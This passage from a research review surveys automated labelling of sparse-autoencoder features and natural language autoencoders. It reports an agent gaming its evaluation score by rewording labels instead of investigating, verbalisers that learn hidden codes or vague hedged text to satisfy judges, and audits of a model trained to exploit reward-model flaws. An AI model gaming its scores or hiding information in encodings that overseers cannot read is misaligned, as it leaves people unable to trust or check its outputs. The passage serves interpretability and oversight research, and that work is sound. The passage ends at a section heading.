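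Ten of the 19 faulty labels failed because they were hard to read or ignored the output, and neither fault necessarily lowers a detection or fuzzing score. The overall failure rate of 38% is a rough estimate. With 50 features, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 26% to 52%, and Parkhamchuk and Payne applied criteria they had set themselves.

### What the agent did with its tools

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, with tools modelled on what a researcher can do on Neuronpedia. It could look at a feature's strongest activations, samples from across its activation range, and similar passages that don't activate it. To test a hypothesis, it could write text that should activate the feature, text that should not, pairs of sentences that differ only in the supposed trigger, and difficult cases meant to refute the hypothesis. For one feature, it tried sentences about music videos, and the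 results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to the word "video" in general.

Two of the tools were for output-centric features. One listed the tokens that a feature makes more likely. The other did steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model generates text and seeing how the text changes. Parkhamchuk and Payne also let the agent save its findings and look them up later, because it tended to lose track of early ones in long runs. The agent could also get a draft label scored.

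The experiments sometimes led to a better label. Delphi had labelled one feature as responding to the preposition "on", and the agent found that it responds to nouns about television. But the agent often reworded its label instead of running more experiments. On feature 7, it ran five rounds of experiments on four theories, then reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating the feature any further.

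An improvement that small could easily be luck. If the scores of 45 equally good wordings had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the highest score would be about 2 points above the average.

In several runs the agent found a correct label partway through, then revised it into a worse one. It rarely used the steering tool, because knowing a feature's effect on the output doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels moved towards Delphi's style, which the judge scored higher, though they still found the agent's labels generally shorter and more readable than Delphi's. They concluded that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the score. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring result.

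The agent was also expensive, costing $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Labelling all 16,384 features of this one SAE would cost roughly $6,000 to $28,000, compared with about $3 at the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing labels in a single step.

### Experts scored lowest

For comparison, experts in mechanistic interpretability also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia to test their own prompts and steer the model. Twenty-seven features had a scored label from all three sources.

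| Label written by | Features won | Average | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 13 | 83.8% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Agent | 13 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Human experts | 1 | 67.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

The embedding score turns the label and the passages into vectors and measures whether the active passages are closer to the label than the inactive ones. It doesn't use a judge's answers.

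Although 27 features is a small sample, chance is very unlikely to explain the experts' result. If each source were equally likely to win, the experts would win nine features on average, and the probability of their winning one or none would be less than one in a thousand. The agent's and Delphi's results are too close to show which is better. Parkhamchuk and Payne report a correlation of 0.81 between the agent's scores and Delphi's, which they take as a sign that the two write in similar styles. But the scores would also be correlated if some features were easier to label than others.

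Haiku wrote Delphi's labels, ran the agent and judged all the labels, so the experts' labels were the only ones the judge had not written. Oikarinen and Weng had warned against using the same model to write and judge labels. Rescoring the labels with another developer's model would be an easy way to find out how much this affected the scores.

### Three labels the judge marked down

For feature 1, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature fires on "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date", and this label scored 59%.

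Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's. A judge that applied both labels literally would therefore accept at least as many active passages with the expert's label, and its score could fall only if it also accepted inactive passages containing "thus far" or "to date". If half of the test passages were inactive, a fall of 38.5 points would require at least 77% of the inactive passages to contain one of those phrases. The phrases are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so the judge must have misapplied the longer label, probably by rejecting many passages that contained "so far".

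The expert also seems to have been right about the feature. Neuronpedia lists "date" and "far" as the tokens the feature promotes most, and "thus" and "so" among those it suppresses most. This fits a feature that fires on the first word of "so far" or "to date" and helps predict the second. Delphi's label isn't bad, though. At 97.5% on a balanced test, the judge missed at most 5% of the active passages, so either the other phrases are rare or the judge treated them as equivalent to "so far". A reader with the short label would predict most activations correctly but wouldn't learn that the feature also covers "to date".

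The expert wrote that feature 11 "anticipates the next token being related to applications". This label scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Neuronpedia again supports the expert, because the tokens the feature promotes most include "applications", "uses" and "usage". But the low score is partly fair, because to predict where the feature fires, the judge would have to work out what the model will predict next at each point in a passage, and a person would find that hard too. A label that described both the effect and the text that usually precedes it would be more useful to both the judge and a person.

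The expert's label for feature 7, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A judge that got no useful information from the label would score around 50%, so this judge was systematically giving the wrong answer. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the label was accurate when they tested it by hand, and they attribute the low scores to the judge.

The label itself may be wrong here. Neuronpedia's automatic label for feature 7 is "conjunctions and transitional phrases that signify contrast or condition". The two labels partly agree, since conjunctions are grammatical words, but the automatic one includes nothing about nonstandard usage. If the words are used normally, anyone looking for odd usage would reject the active passages and accept some odd inactive ones, and so score below chance. The automatic label could instead be the wrong one, and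 testing a few new sentences would help settle this.

### Whether some features have no good label

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that many features have no clean one-sentence description, which would put a ceiling on every method's score. To look for one, they sorted the features by concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The table gives the average of the three scores.

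| Concentration | Features | Best score | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The best score does fall as the activation spreads over more tokens. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) provides separate evidence that some features are hard to describe. Tian and colleagues wrote no labels. They had language models write new text with the same meaning as a feature's activating examples, and found that many features that look interpretable often fail to fire on it. People confirmed that the new text resembled the original examples. Sensitivity, their term for how reliably a feature fires on such text, fell on average as SAEs got larger.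 For a feature with low sensitivity, a label that names the meaning shared by the examples will be too broad, however well it is worded.

A ceiling can't explain why the experts did worse than the automatic methods. On the most concentrated features, the automatic labels averaged about 90%, so those features have short descriptions that the judge can use, yet the experts averaged only 70%. The experts trailed the best score by 21.6 points in the most concentrated group and by 17.2 in the most diffuse, which doesn't fit Parkhamchuk and Payne's claim that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse.

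The paper also compares two broad labels. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on one test and 99% on the other, while "function words in narrative text", a label for a different feature, scored 39% and 68%. The paper attributes the difference to the features, but the second label is less informative than the first because almost any story contains function words.

The embedding scores also suggest that the gap comes largely from the judge. The experts are only 1.6 points behind on that measure, so their labels seem to identify the right subjects and to lose most of their points when Haiku has to apply them as rules. This evidence isn't conclusive, because comparing embeddings may be too crude to detect a mistaken qualification.

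The most likely explanation is that Haiku handled qualifications badly and that a few of the expert labels were mistaken or hard to use. Parkhamchuk and Payne call the expert labels better by five criteria of their own, but the experts had written the labels to meet those criteria. A fairer comparison would give both sets of labels to people who had never seen the features and ask them to predict activations.

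### Labels that describe the output

One response to these results is to make the score also cover the feature's effect on the output. If the agent neglected steering because steering didn't raise its score, this should change its behaviour. EleutherAI had already noted that the tokens a feature promotes are useful for sharpening labels. An agent rewarded only for describing the input could even get worse at describing the feature's effect on the output, since Paulo and colleagues found that several input-based scores correlated negatively with one based on intervening on the feature.

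The last finding is cited by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, who compared labels written from different kinds of evidence. The usual evidence is the text that activates a feature most strongly. Their first alternative takes the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ and multiplies it by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token:

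$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

The largest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ show which tokens the feature promotes. The second alternative records which tokens' scores change most when the feature is amplified as the model reads random text. In each case, GPT-4o mini writes a label from the evidence.

One of their examples is a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes the idea of war. A reader needs both facts to understand that the feature helps the model write "trade war" or "bidding war".

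Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. For the input, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output, they amplified the feature and, separately, two random features while the model continued some short prompts. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, which guessing would achieve a third of the time. These are the pass rates for two groups of SAE features:

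| Evidence behind the label | Llama-3.1: input | Llama-3.1: output | GPT-2: input | GPT-2: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| Tokens from the projection | 20.2% | 48.2% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| Tokens changed by amplifying | 25.4% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| All three kinds together | 62.7% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 47.2% |

For these features, labels based only on output evidence did much worse on the input test and had no clear advantage on the output test, where the margins of error are 2 to 3 points. In the paper's main results, which cover other SAEs and neurons, the output-centric labels scored higher on the output test.

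Combining the evidence also raised the pass rates on the input test, from 56.4% to 62.7% and from 44.4% to 60.4%. So Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent might have gained something from its output tools even if its score did not depend on the output. But this input test was lenient. Its inactive sentences were unrelated to the label, so the label "the word stop" would pass the test even if the feature fired only on "don't stop".

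They also tested Transluce's neuron labels, which Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. These labels did better than any other kind on the input test, because selection had improved the part of the label that the score measured, but they did worse than the output-centric labels on the output test.

Six graduate students then rated labels for 100 features. Their ratings broadly followed the same pattern, with the combined labels best on both sides. The students apparently found it hard to detect a feature's effect on generated text. In a separate check of 100 features, the judge model did better than three human annotators at matching labels to the amplified texts.

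### An agent scored on both sides

In September 2026, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) described DAFI, an agent that uses the wider score. DAFI writes three labels per feature: one for what activates the feature, one for what it promotes, and one for how the two are connected. It revises them for up to ten rounds, using a separate score for each label.

For the input score, a model reads the label and writes prompts that should activate the feature, along with closely related prompts that should not. If $A$ is the share of the first group that activates the feature and $B$ the share of the second that does not, the score is

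$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

This test measures the feature's real activations and is designed to find near misses, so an overly broad label should score lower. But the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes both the label and the test prompts, so the test would not detect a misreading that the model made both times.

For the output score, Liu and colleagues activate the feature more strongly and record the change $\Delta(v)$ in the model's score for each token $v$. A judge marks the tokens that the label covers. With $T^+$ for the most promoted tokens, $T^-$ for the most suppressed ones, and $a_v = 1$ if the label covers $v$ and 0 otherwise:

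$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) - \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

Suppose a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The label "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and no suppressed token, so it scores 5/6 = 0.83. "Words about animals" covers all four words, including "fierce", so it scores (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67.

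An early version of the score counted only the share of promoted tokens that a label covered. Under that version, "words about animals" would have scored 1.00 and "affectionate words" 0.67. Liu and colleagues found it easy to game with broad labels, so they added the suppressed tokens to the score.

The penalty works only if the suppressed tokens include near misses, meaning tokens that an overly broad label would wrongly cover. For feature 1, Neuronpedia lists "thus" and "so", which a careless label might well cover. Its list for feature 44 includes "chaff" and "StringCopy", which hardly any label for that feature would cover, however broad. Neuronpedia's lists may not match what DAFI would measure, but they suggest that the penalty's protection varies a great deal between features.

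The judge rates the third label from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supports the connection. A feature passes overall if both $A$ and $B$ are at least 0.8, the output score is at least 0.5, and this rating is at least 4.

The number of features that passed rose from 20 of 250 before any revision to 200 afterwards. On 100 features, DAFI averaged 91.4% for the input, compared with 78.3% for the earlier agent in *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes several labels, tests them by experiment, and describes only the input. For the output, DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for the amplification method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. A large part of that advantage was to be expected, because DAFI revised its labels to raise these scores and the amplification method did not.

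The agent also stops once a feature passes, so many passing features only just meet the requirements. Lowering the required rating for the connection from 4 to 3 leaves the pass rate at 80.0%, while raising it to 5 cuts the rate to 16.4%. Raising the requirement for $A$ and $B$ from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it to 49.6%.

DAFI saves revisions that worked and reuses them on later features. After 120 features, its pass rate on 50 other features had risen from 58% to 92%. Some of what it learned must concern the features, because the input score depends on real activations. It could also have learned what kind of connection the judge scores highly, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

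A wider score did bring out information that an input label leaves out. Among 215 features whose input and output labels both passed, only 29.3% had two labels that described the same concept. One feature responds to tourism and promotes names such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", and no one could establish a connection between the two. Parkhamchuk and Payne had counted only about 15% of features as output-centric, but that is a narrower class, limited to features that the output describes better than the input does.

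To check the judge, Liu and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, repeat the output and connection ratings from the same evidence. The two models agreed on whether a label passed in 87.1% of output ratings and 80.4% of connection ratings. At least 80% of the selected connection labels had passed, so if the labels in this check passed at a similar rate, a judge that approved every connection label would have agreed with DeepSeek about as often. The rank correlations, 0.81 for the output and 0.65 for the connection, are more informative. GPT-5.6-Sol did not repeat the input test, so this check does not rule out a shared misreading there.

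Two researchers also rated the connection labels for 40 features, chosen to include low, middling and high scores, without seeing the judge's ratings or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's, and their pass-or-fail decisions matched the judge's in 38 and 37 of the 40 cases. These are strong results for a small sample, and because it included both good and bad labels, a rater would not have achieved them by approving everything. But both raters had co-written the paper and were experienced with SAEs. They also judged whether an explanation was plausible with the evidence in front of them, which is easier than using a label to predict what a feature will do.

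## Text trained to let a second model rebuild an activation

DAFI and the agents before it revised their labels against a judge that never changed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that trains the judge along with the writer. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a text about an activation. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training adjusts both models to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

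The verbaliser's text describes a whole activation, which is the full list of numbers at one layer for a single token in one passage. The reconstructor has to work out these thousands of numbers from the text. A feature label describes only one feature, but it has to hold for every passage in which that feature fires.

The reconstructor is still a judge, because its error is the score. Transluce's judge was already trained when it selected labels for training the explainer, so those labels had to suit a fixed model, but the reconstructor keeps changing and learns to use whatever the verbaliser writes. If the verbaliser began to write "rabbit" for activations about tax, the reconstructor would learn to turn "rabbit" into activations about tax, and the score would be no worse.

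### How the two models learn

Both models begin as copies of the target model, whose activations the verbaliser describes. The activation replaces the vector for one special token in the verbaliser's prompt, and the verbaliser then writes its text. The reconstructor is a shortened copy that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads the text, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its state at the last token into the rebuilt activation.

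With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for a text that the verbaliser $AV$ writes about it, and $AR(z)$ for the activation that the reconstructor builds from the text, the loss is the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

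$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor reduced it to 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable, or even to relate to what the activation means.

Plain copies of the target model made a poor starting point because the verbaliser had never seen an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. To give both models a warm start, the researchers cut off text snippets at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each snippet. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the analysis. This alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

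Claude saw the snippets but not the activations. It had to list the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next word, and say what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. One snippet about Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude wrote that the text had to complete the name of the Joseon Dynasty. This is only a sensible guess about what a model would be computing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases. Other researchers have since tried starting from deliberately implausible guesses.

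Reinforcement learning follows the warm start. At each step, the verbaliser writes several texts for every activation in a batch. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary training on these texts, with the real activations as its targets. At the same time, each text earns the verbaliser a reward based on the reconstruction error:

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

The verbaliser then shifts towards texts that earned more than the others written for the same activation. In practice, the researchers used the logarithm of the error and subtracted a penalty, so that the verbaliser maximises

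$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(h,z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(AV \,\|\, AV_{\text{init}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV}\left[\log \frac{AV(z \mid h)}{AV_{\text{init}}(z \mid h)}\right]$$

Here $AV_{\text{init}}$ is the verbaliser after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A text that is now a thousand times more likely than at the start adds log 1000, or about 6.9, to the quantity that $\beta$ multiplies. The penalty therefore grows as the verbaliser moves away from its original way of writing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it kept the text fluent. Like the divergence term in Schulz and Fallows' search, the penalty discourages unusual wording but does nothing to prevent fluent false statements.

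### What training did to readability

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The verbaliser was encoding information in a form that the reconstructor could decode but no person could understand, much like optimised prompts that work on a model but are meaningless to readers.

With the warm start, the text stayed readable and the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of training on 16 GPUs raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The texts kept the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings.

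Writing quality nevertheless fell steadily during training, which did not surprise Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, since they never rewarded good writing. In informal experiments, basing the reward on the plain error instead of its logarithm gave much better writing at the same FVE, although training was slower. Two verbalisers with the same score can therefore differ a good deal in how readable their text is.

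A hidden code might be harder to notice than clumsy writing. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French, all of which kept the meaning, and measured how far the FVE dropped. If the reconstructor relied on particular wording or order, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. They caused only small drops, which did not grow over training.

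Two other changes, rewriting the text to make it coherent and cutting it to two or three sentences, hurt reconstruction more. Both remove information, the first by deleting claims that contradict each other, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't consider the larger drops clear evidence of a code. That is reasonable, though it is a little odd that contradictory claims should help the reconstructor. The drops may also have grown late in training, which would be worth following up.

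The test can catch codes that depend on wording but not codes that depend on meaning. If "rabbit" stood for tax, the French translation would contain "lapin", and a reconstructor that can process French could still decode it as tax. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimisation would eventually produce hidden codes, although they have not seen any in runs with a warm start.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this second kind in a small artificial setting. Each input was a story or marketplace listing made by filling slots in a template, so the true content was always known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Training the verbaliser first on correct descriptions didn't prevent this. In one case, the code used a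 slot whose content the target model had not yet processed, so the text could not have been describing that content.

Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's texts. Changing the wording in the coded slots made the reconstruction clearly worse in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims mattered as much as before. A second judge is more useful here than for rescoring labels in ordinary English, because an independent model can't read a code that two other models developed together. However, these were toy models, and their codes are not evidence that Anthropic's verbalisers have any.

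### What training did to meaning

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to measure whether the texts became more informative. In one, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking one option. The square is always on the correct option or on a wrong one, and the text about the activation should reveal which. Results on all five tests improved during training for three Claude models. Some gains were small, and on one classification test the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original input would probably do well on all five, so the tests mainly show that the texts got better.

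Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed harder tests for the small model Qwen3-8B. They asked it for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Its answers were nearly always more accurate when it read the verbaliser's texts about its own activations than when it read the document. The texts therefore contained information that the model had encoded but could not report when asked directly.

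More training did not always help. Across 12 runs, every test result improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, some kept improving and others stayed flat, but two got worse while the reconstruction was still improving. One was the test on the period of a book. The other tested whether the text mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula, when Qwen had to answer a mathematics problem immediately. The pattern resembles the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found when they optimised against a reward model. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace facts of little use for rebuilding the activation with facts that are more useful for that but less interesting to a person. For instance, repeating the input word for word would help the reconstructor a lot, but a reader would learn nothing new from it.

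False claims are the more serious problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in each text that could be checked against the input and judge whether they were true. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's text included the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source that the passage did not name. For a couplet about a man and a carrot, the text quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the input.

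The reconstructor helps somewhat to tell true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the topic worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. But these differences are too noisy to settle whether any particular claim is true. Repetition is another clue, since claims that recur in the texts for neighbouring tokens are more often true.

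If true claims help more, further training might be expected to remove the false ones. A simple calculation suggests why it might not. Suppose that one detail, such as which king a passage is about, accounts for a small share $s$ of the variance in the activations. A text that leaves the detail out loses the whole of that share. Now suppose that the verbaliser always names a king and is right with probability $p$, and that a wrong king has nothing in common with the right one. The reconstructor will learn to trust the name only in part. Its best policy is to shrink the adjustment it makes for the named king by the factor $p$, which leaves an average error of

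$$s\,(1 - p^2)$$

With $p = 0.5$, the error is $0.75s$, so a verbaliser that names the wrong king half the time still scores better than one that leaves the king out. The error would be lower still if the wrong king came from the right dynasty, because much of what the reconstructor infers from the name would be correct. A person reading the name has not learned to discount it as the reconstructor has, and will probably take it as fact.

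Dingeto's test on a released verbaliser for Qwen-2.5-7B supports the idea that details matter little to the score. The reconstructions were good, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced specific claims in the text with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, since the test also missed many cases in a check where the activation was known to contain the information. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the text's general subject seems to account for most of the score.

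Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, had already seen signs of this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, and Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good".

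Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Using the judge for the last fifty steps of training made the checkable claims considerably more accurate and did little harm on most other tests. When they used it throughout training, the texts became vague and hedged. Vague texts make few claims that a judge can mark as false, so the verbaliser had learned an easy way to score well on this measure too.

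### Editing the text to change the model

Claims about the input can be checked against the input, but claims about what the model is planning or suspects cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a few of these by editing the text. In the couplet, the first line ends with "grab it", and the verbaliser's text at that point suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the text, along with "habit" and "carrot", which became "house" and "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

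$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z)$$

Adding a scaled version of $\Delta$ to the model's activation at the end of the first line changed the rhyme. "Rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the steering worked cleanly only about half the time.

This result is good evidence that the reconstructor interprets "rabbit" and "mouse" in their ordinary senses, but weaker evidence that the model had planned the rabbit, because steering a model towards "mouse" might produce a mouse whatever it had planned. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit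 changed only the description of the reward, so it could not have worked simply by promoting a word that appears in the answer.

### Imperfect text in audits

The texts have been useful in audits, where researchers look for hidden problems in a model. In one test, an AI agent had to discover the motive behind the odd habits of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a verbaliser but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without a verbaliser, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

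The texts also helped people find faulty training examples. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts mentioned the language long before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

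In these cases, the text only has to point to something worth checking. Anthropic advises users to read for themes and confirm what they find by other means, and a researcher who does so can tolerate many wrong details. People often use feature labels without such a check, as names for the parts in a larger analysis, where an invented detail would do more harm.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared human and model readers on one question. They used a model to decide whether a text showed that Claude suspected it was being tested, and two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand. The researchers agreed with the model on 97% of the texts. People and the model therefore interpreted the texts similarly on this question, but the comparison doesn't show that the texts were right about what Claude suspected.

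### Labels written directly from feature vectors

A feature's decoder direction is a list of numbers the same length as an activation, so a verbaliser can take it as input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe trying this with SAE features for Gemma-3-27B. Although trained only on whole activations, the verbaliser wrote passable labels for some features. Lin and Chanin call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it sometimes works.

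Lin and Chanin also tried using the reconstructor to judge ordinary labels. It turned each label into a vector, which they compared with the feature's own direction. The scores were almost always very bad. They suspect a conceptual error in their approach, such as a mismatch between feature directions and activations. The reconstructor was also trained on the verbaliser's long texts, so it may not work well on labels of a few words. Either way, a low score from this judge is little evidence against a label.

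Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models specifically for this task. They add a feature's direction to the internal state of a Gemma model while it reads a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:", and the model completes the sentence. With $\mathbf{h}$ for the state at one token, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ for the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar{n}$ for the average length of the states being changed, the new state is

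$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.2. For training, they used up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia. The trained model sees no passages at all, so labelling a new feature takes very little compute. When the researchers added two directions at once, it sometimes combined them sensibly. A feature for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee gave "love of coffee".

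The score is the share of features whose new label agrees with Neuronpedia's, according to a judge. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-3-27B on three sets of features not used in training.

| Training examples | Features with good labels | Features with very good labels | Very good labels, early features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
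| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The early features come first in the SAE's list, and its training gives them priority.

The judge's standard for agreement is loose. The judge is told to accept two labels as matching if they mean the same thing, overlap strongly, or have a strong direct association, or if one is broader than the other. If Neuronpedia's label were "'stop' after 'don't'", "the word stop" would count as a match, and "refusing to give up" might too, though a reader would make very different predictions from the three labels. The low scores without training show that the judge doesn't accept everything, but a better check would be to pair the trained model's labels with the wrong features and count how many the judge still accepted.

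The judge's leniency can also hide cases where the new label is better. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever". The feature consistently peaks on the word "forever", so the shorter label is more exact. The judge could just as easily have counted a match if the two labels had been swapped.

Neuronpedia's labels are an uneven standard. Meng and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand at another layer of the same model. For 155 features, the passages that activated the feature most had no clear pattern in common. Of the other 45 labels, they judged 23 accurate and 22 inaccurate. They therefore had a language model select the better labels for training and testing, and these were generally sound in a check of 50. The scores in the table apply only to features that passed this selection, which excludes most hard-to-label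 features.

Meng and colleagues say that agreement with these labels doesn't establish that a new label is correct. The score never uses the feature's activations. Running detection on SAEVerbalizer's labels, and including inactive passages that nearly fit them, would show how many of the broader matches are wrong about where the feature fires.

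## Equal scores from mostly false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much a verbaliser's texts depend on the guesses that Claude writes for the warm start. They trained the system several times on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changing only Claude's instructions for writing the guesses between runs.

They used Anthropic's released code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With ordinary guesses, the system reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 in Anthropic's run on the full set.

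### Words that carry no information

In the simplest experiment, all of Claude's guesses ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line attributed to the Roman senator Cato. Qwen presumably doesn't hold this view, but Claude could have made it appear to if the sentence had survived training. The warm start taught the verbaliser to add the sentence reliably, but reinforcement learning removed it from all the texts in under 100 steps, about 12% of the training.

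The likely reason is that the sentence took up space. The verbaliser could write at most 150 tokens, and the sentence uses about ten of them. It is the same for every activation, so it tells the reconstructor nothing about which activation to rebuild. With $u$ for the rest of the text and $c$ for the fixed sentence, the best guess at the activation $h$ is the same with or without it:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid u, c] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid u]$$

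Deleting the sentence therefore helps only because it frees ten tokens for words that vary with the activation. Without a length limit, the verbaliser could have added those words and kept the sentence, and the penalty for departing from its original style would have favoured keeping it.

A fixed sentence at the end is easy to drop, so the researchers next told Claude to work a love of Carthage into everything it wrote. One guess likened the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the verbaliser's texts mentioned Carthage, and within 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 texts in 1,000 mentioned it. Neither expressed affection for it, and one was about Carthage College. The metaphors varied with the passage, so they could have carried some information, but a plain description conveys the same thing in fewer tokens.

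These results are reassuring about only one kind of bias. Training removed Carthage because it was little use to the reconstructor, but a false statement that changes with the passage might be very useful to it.

### Starting from false statements

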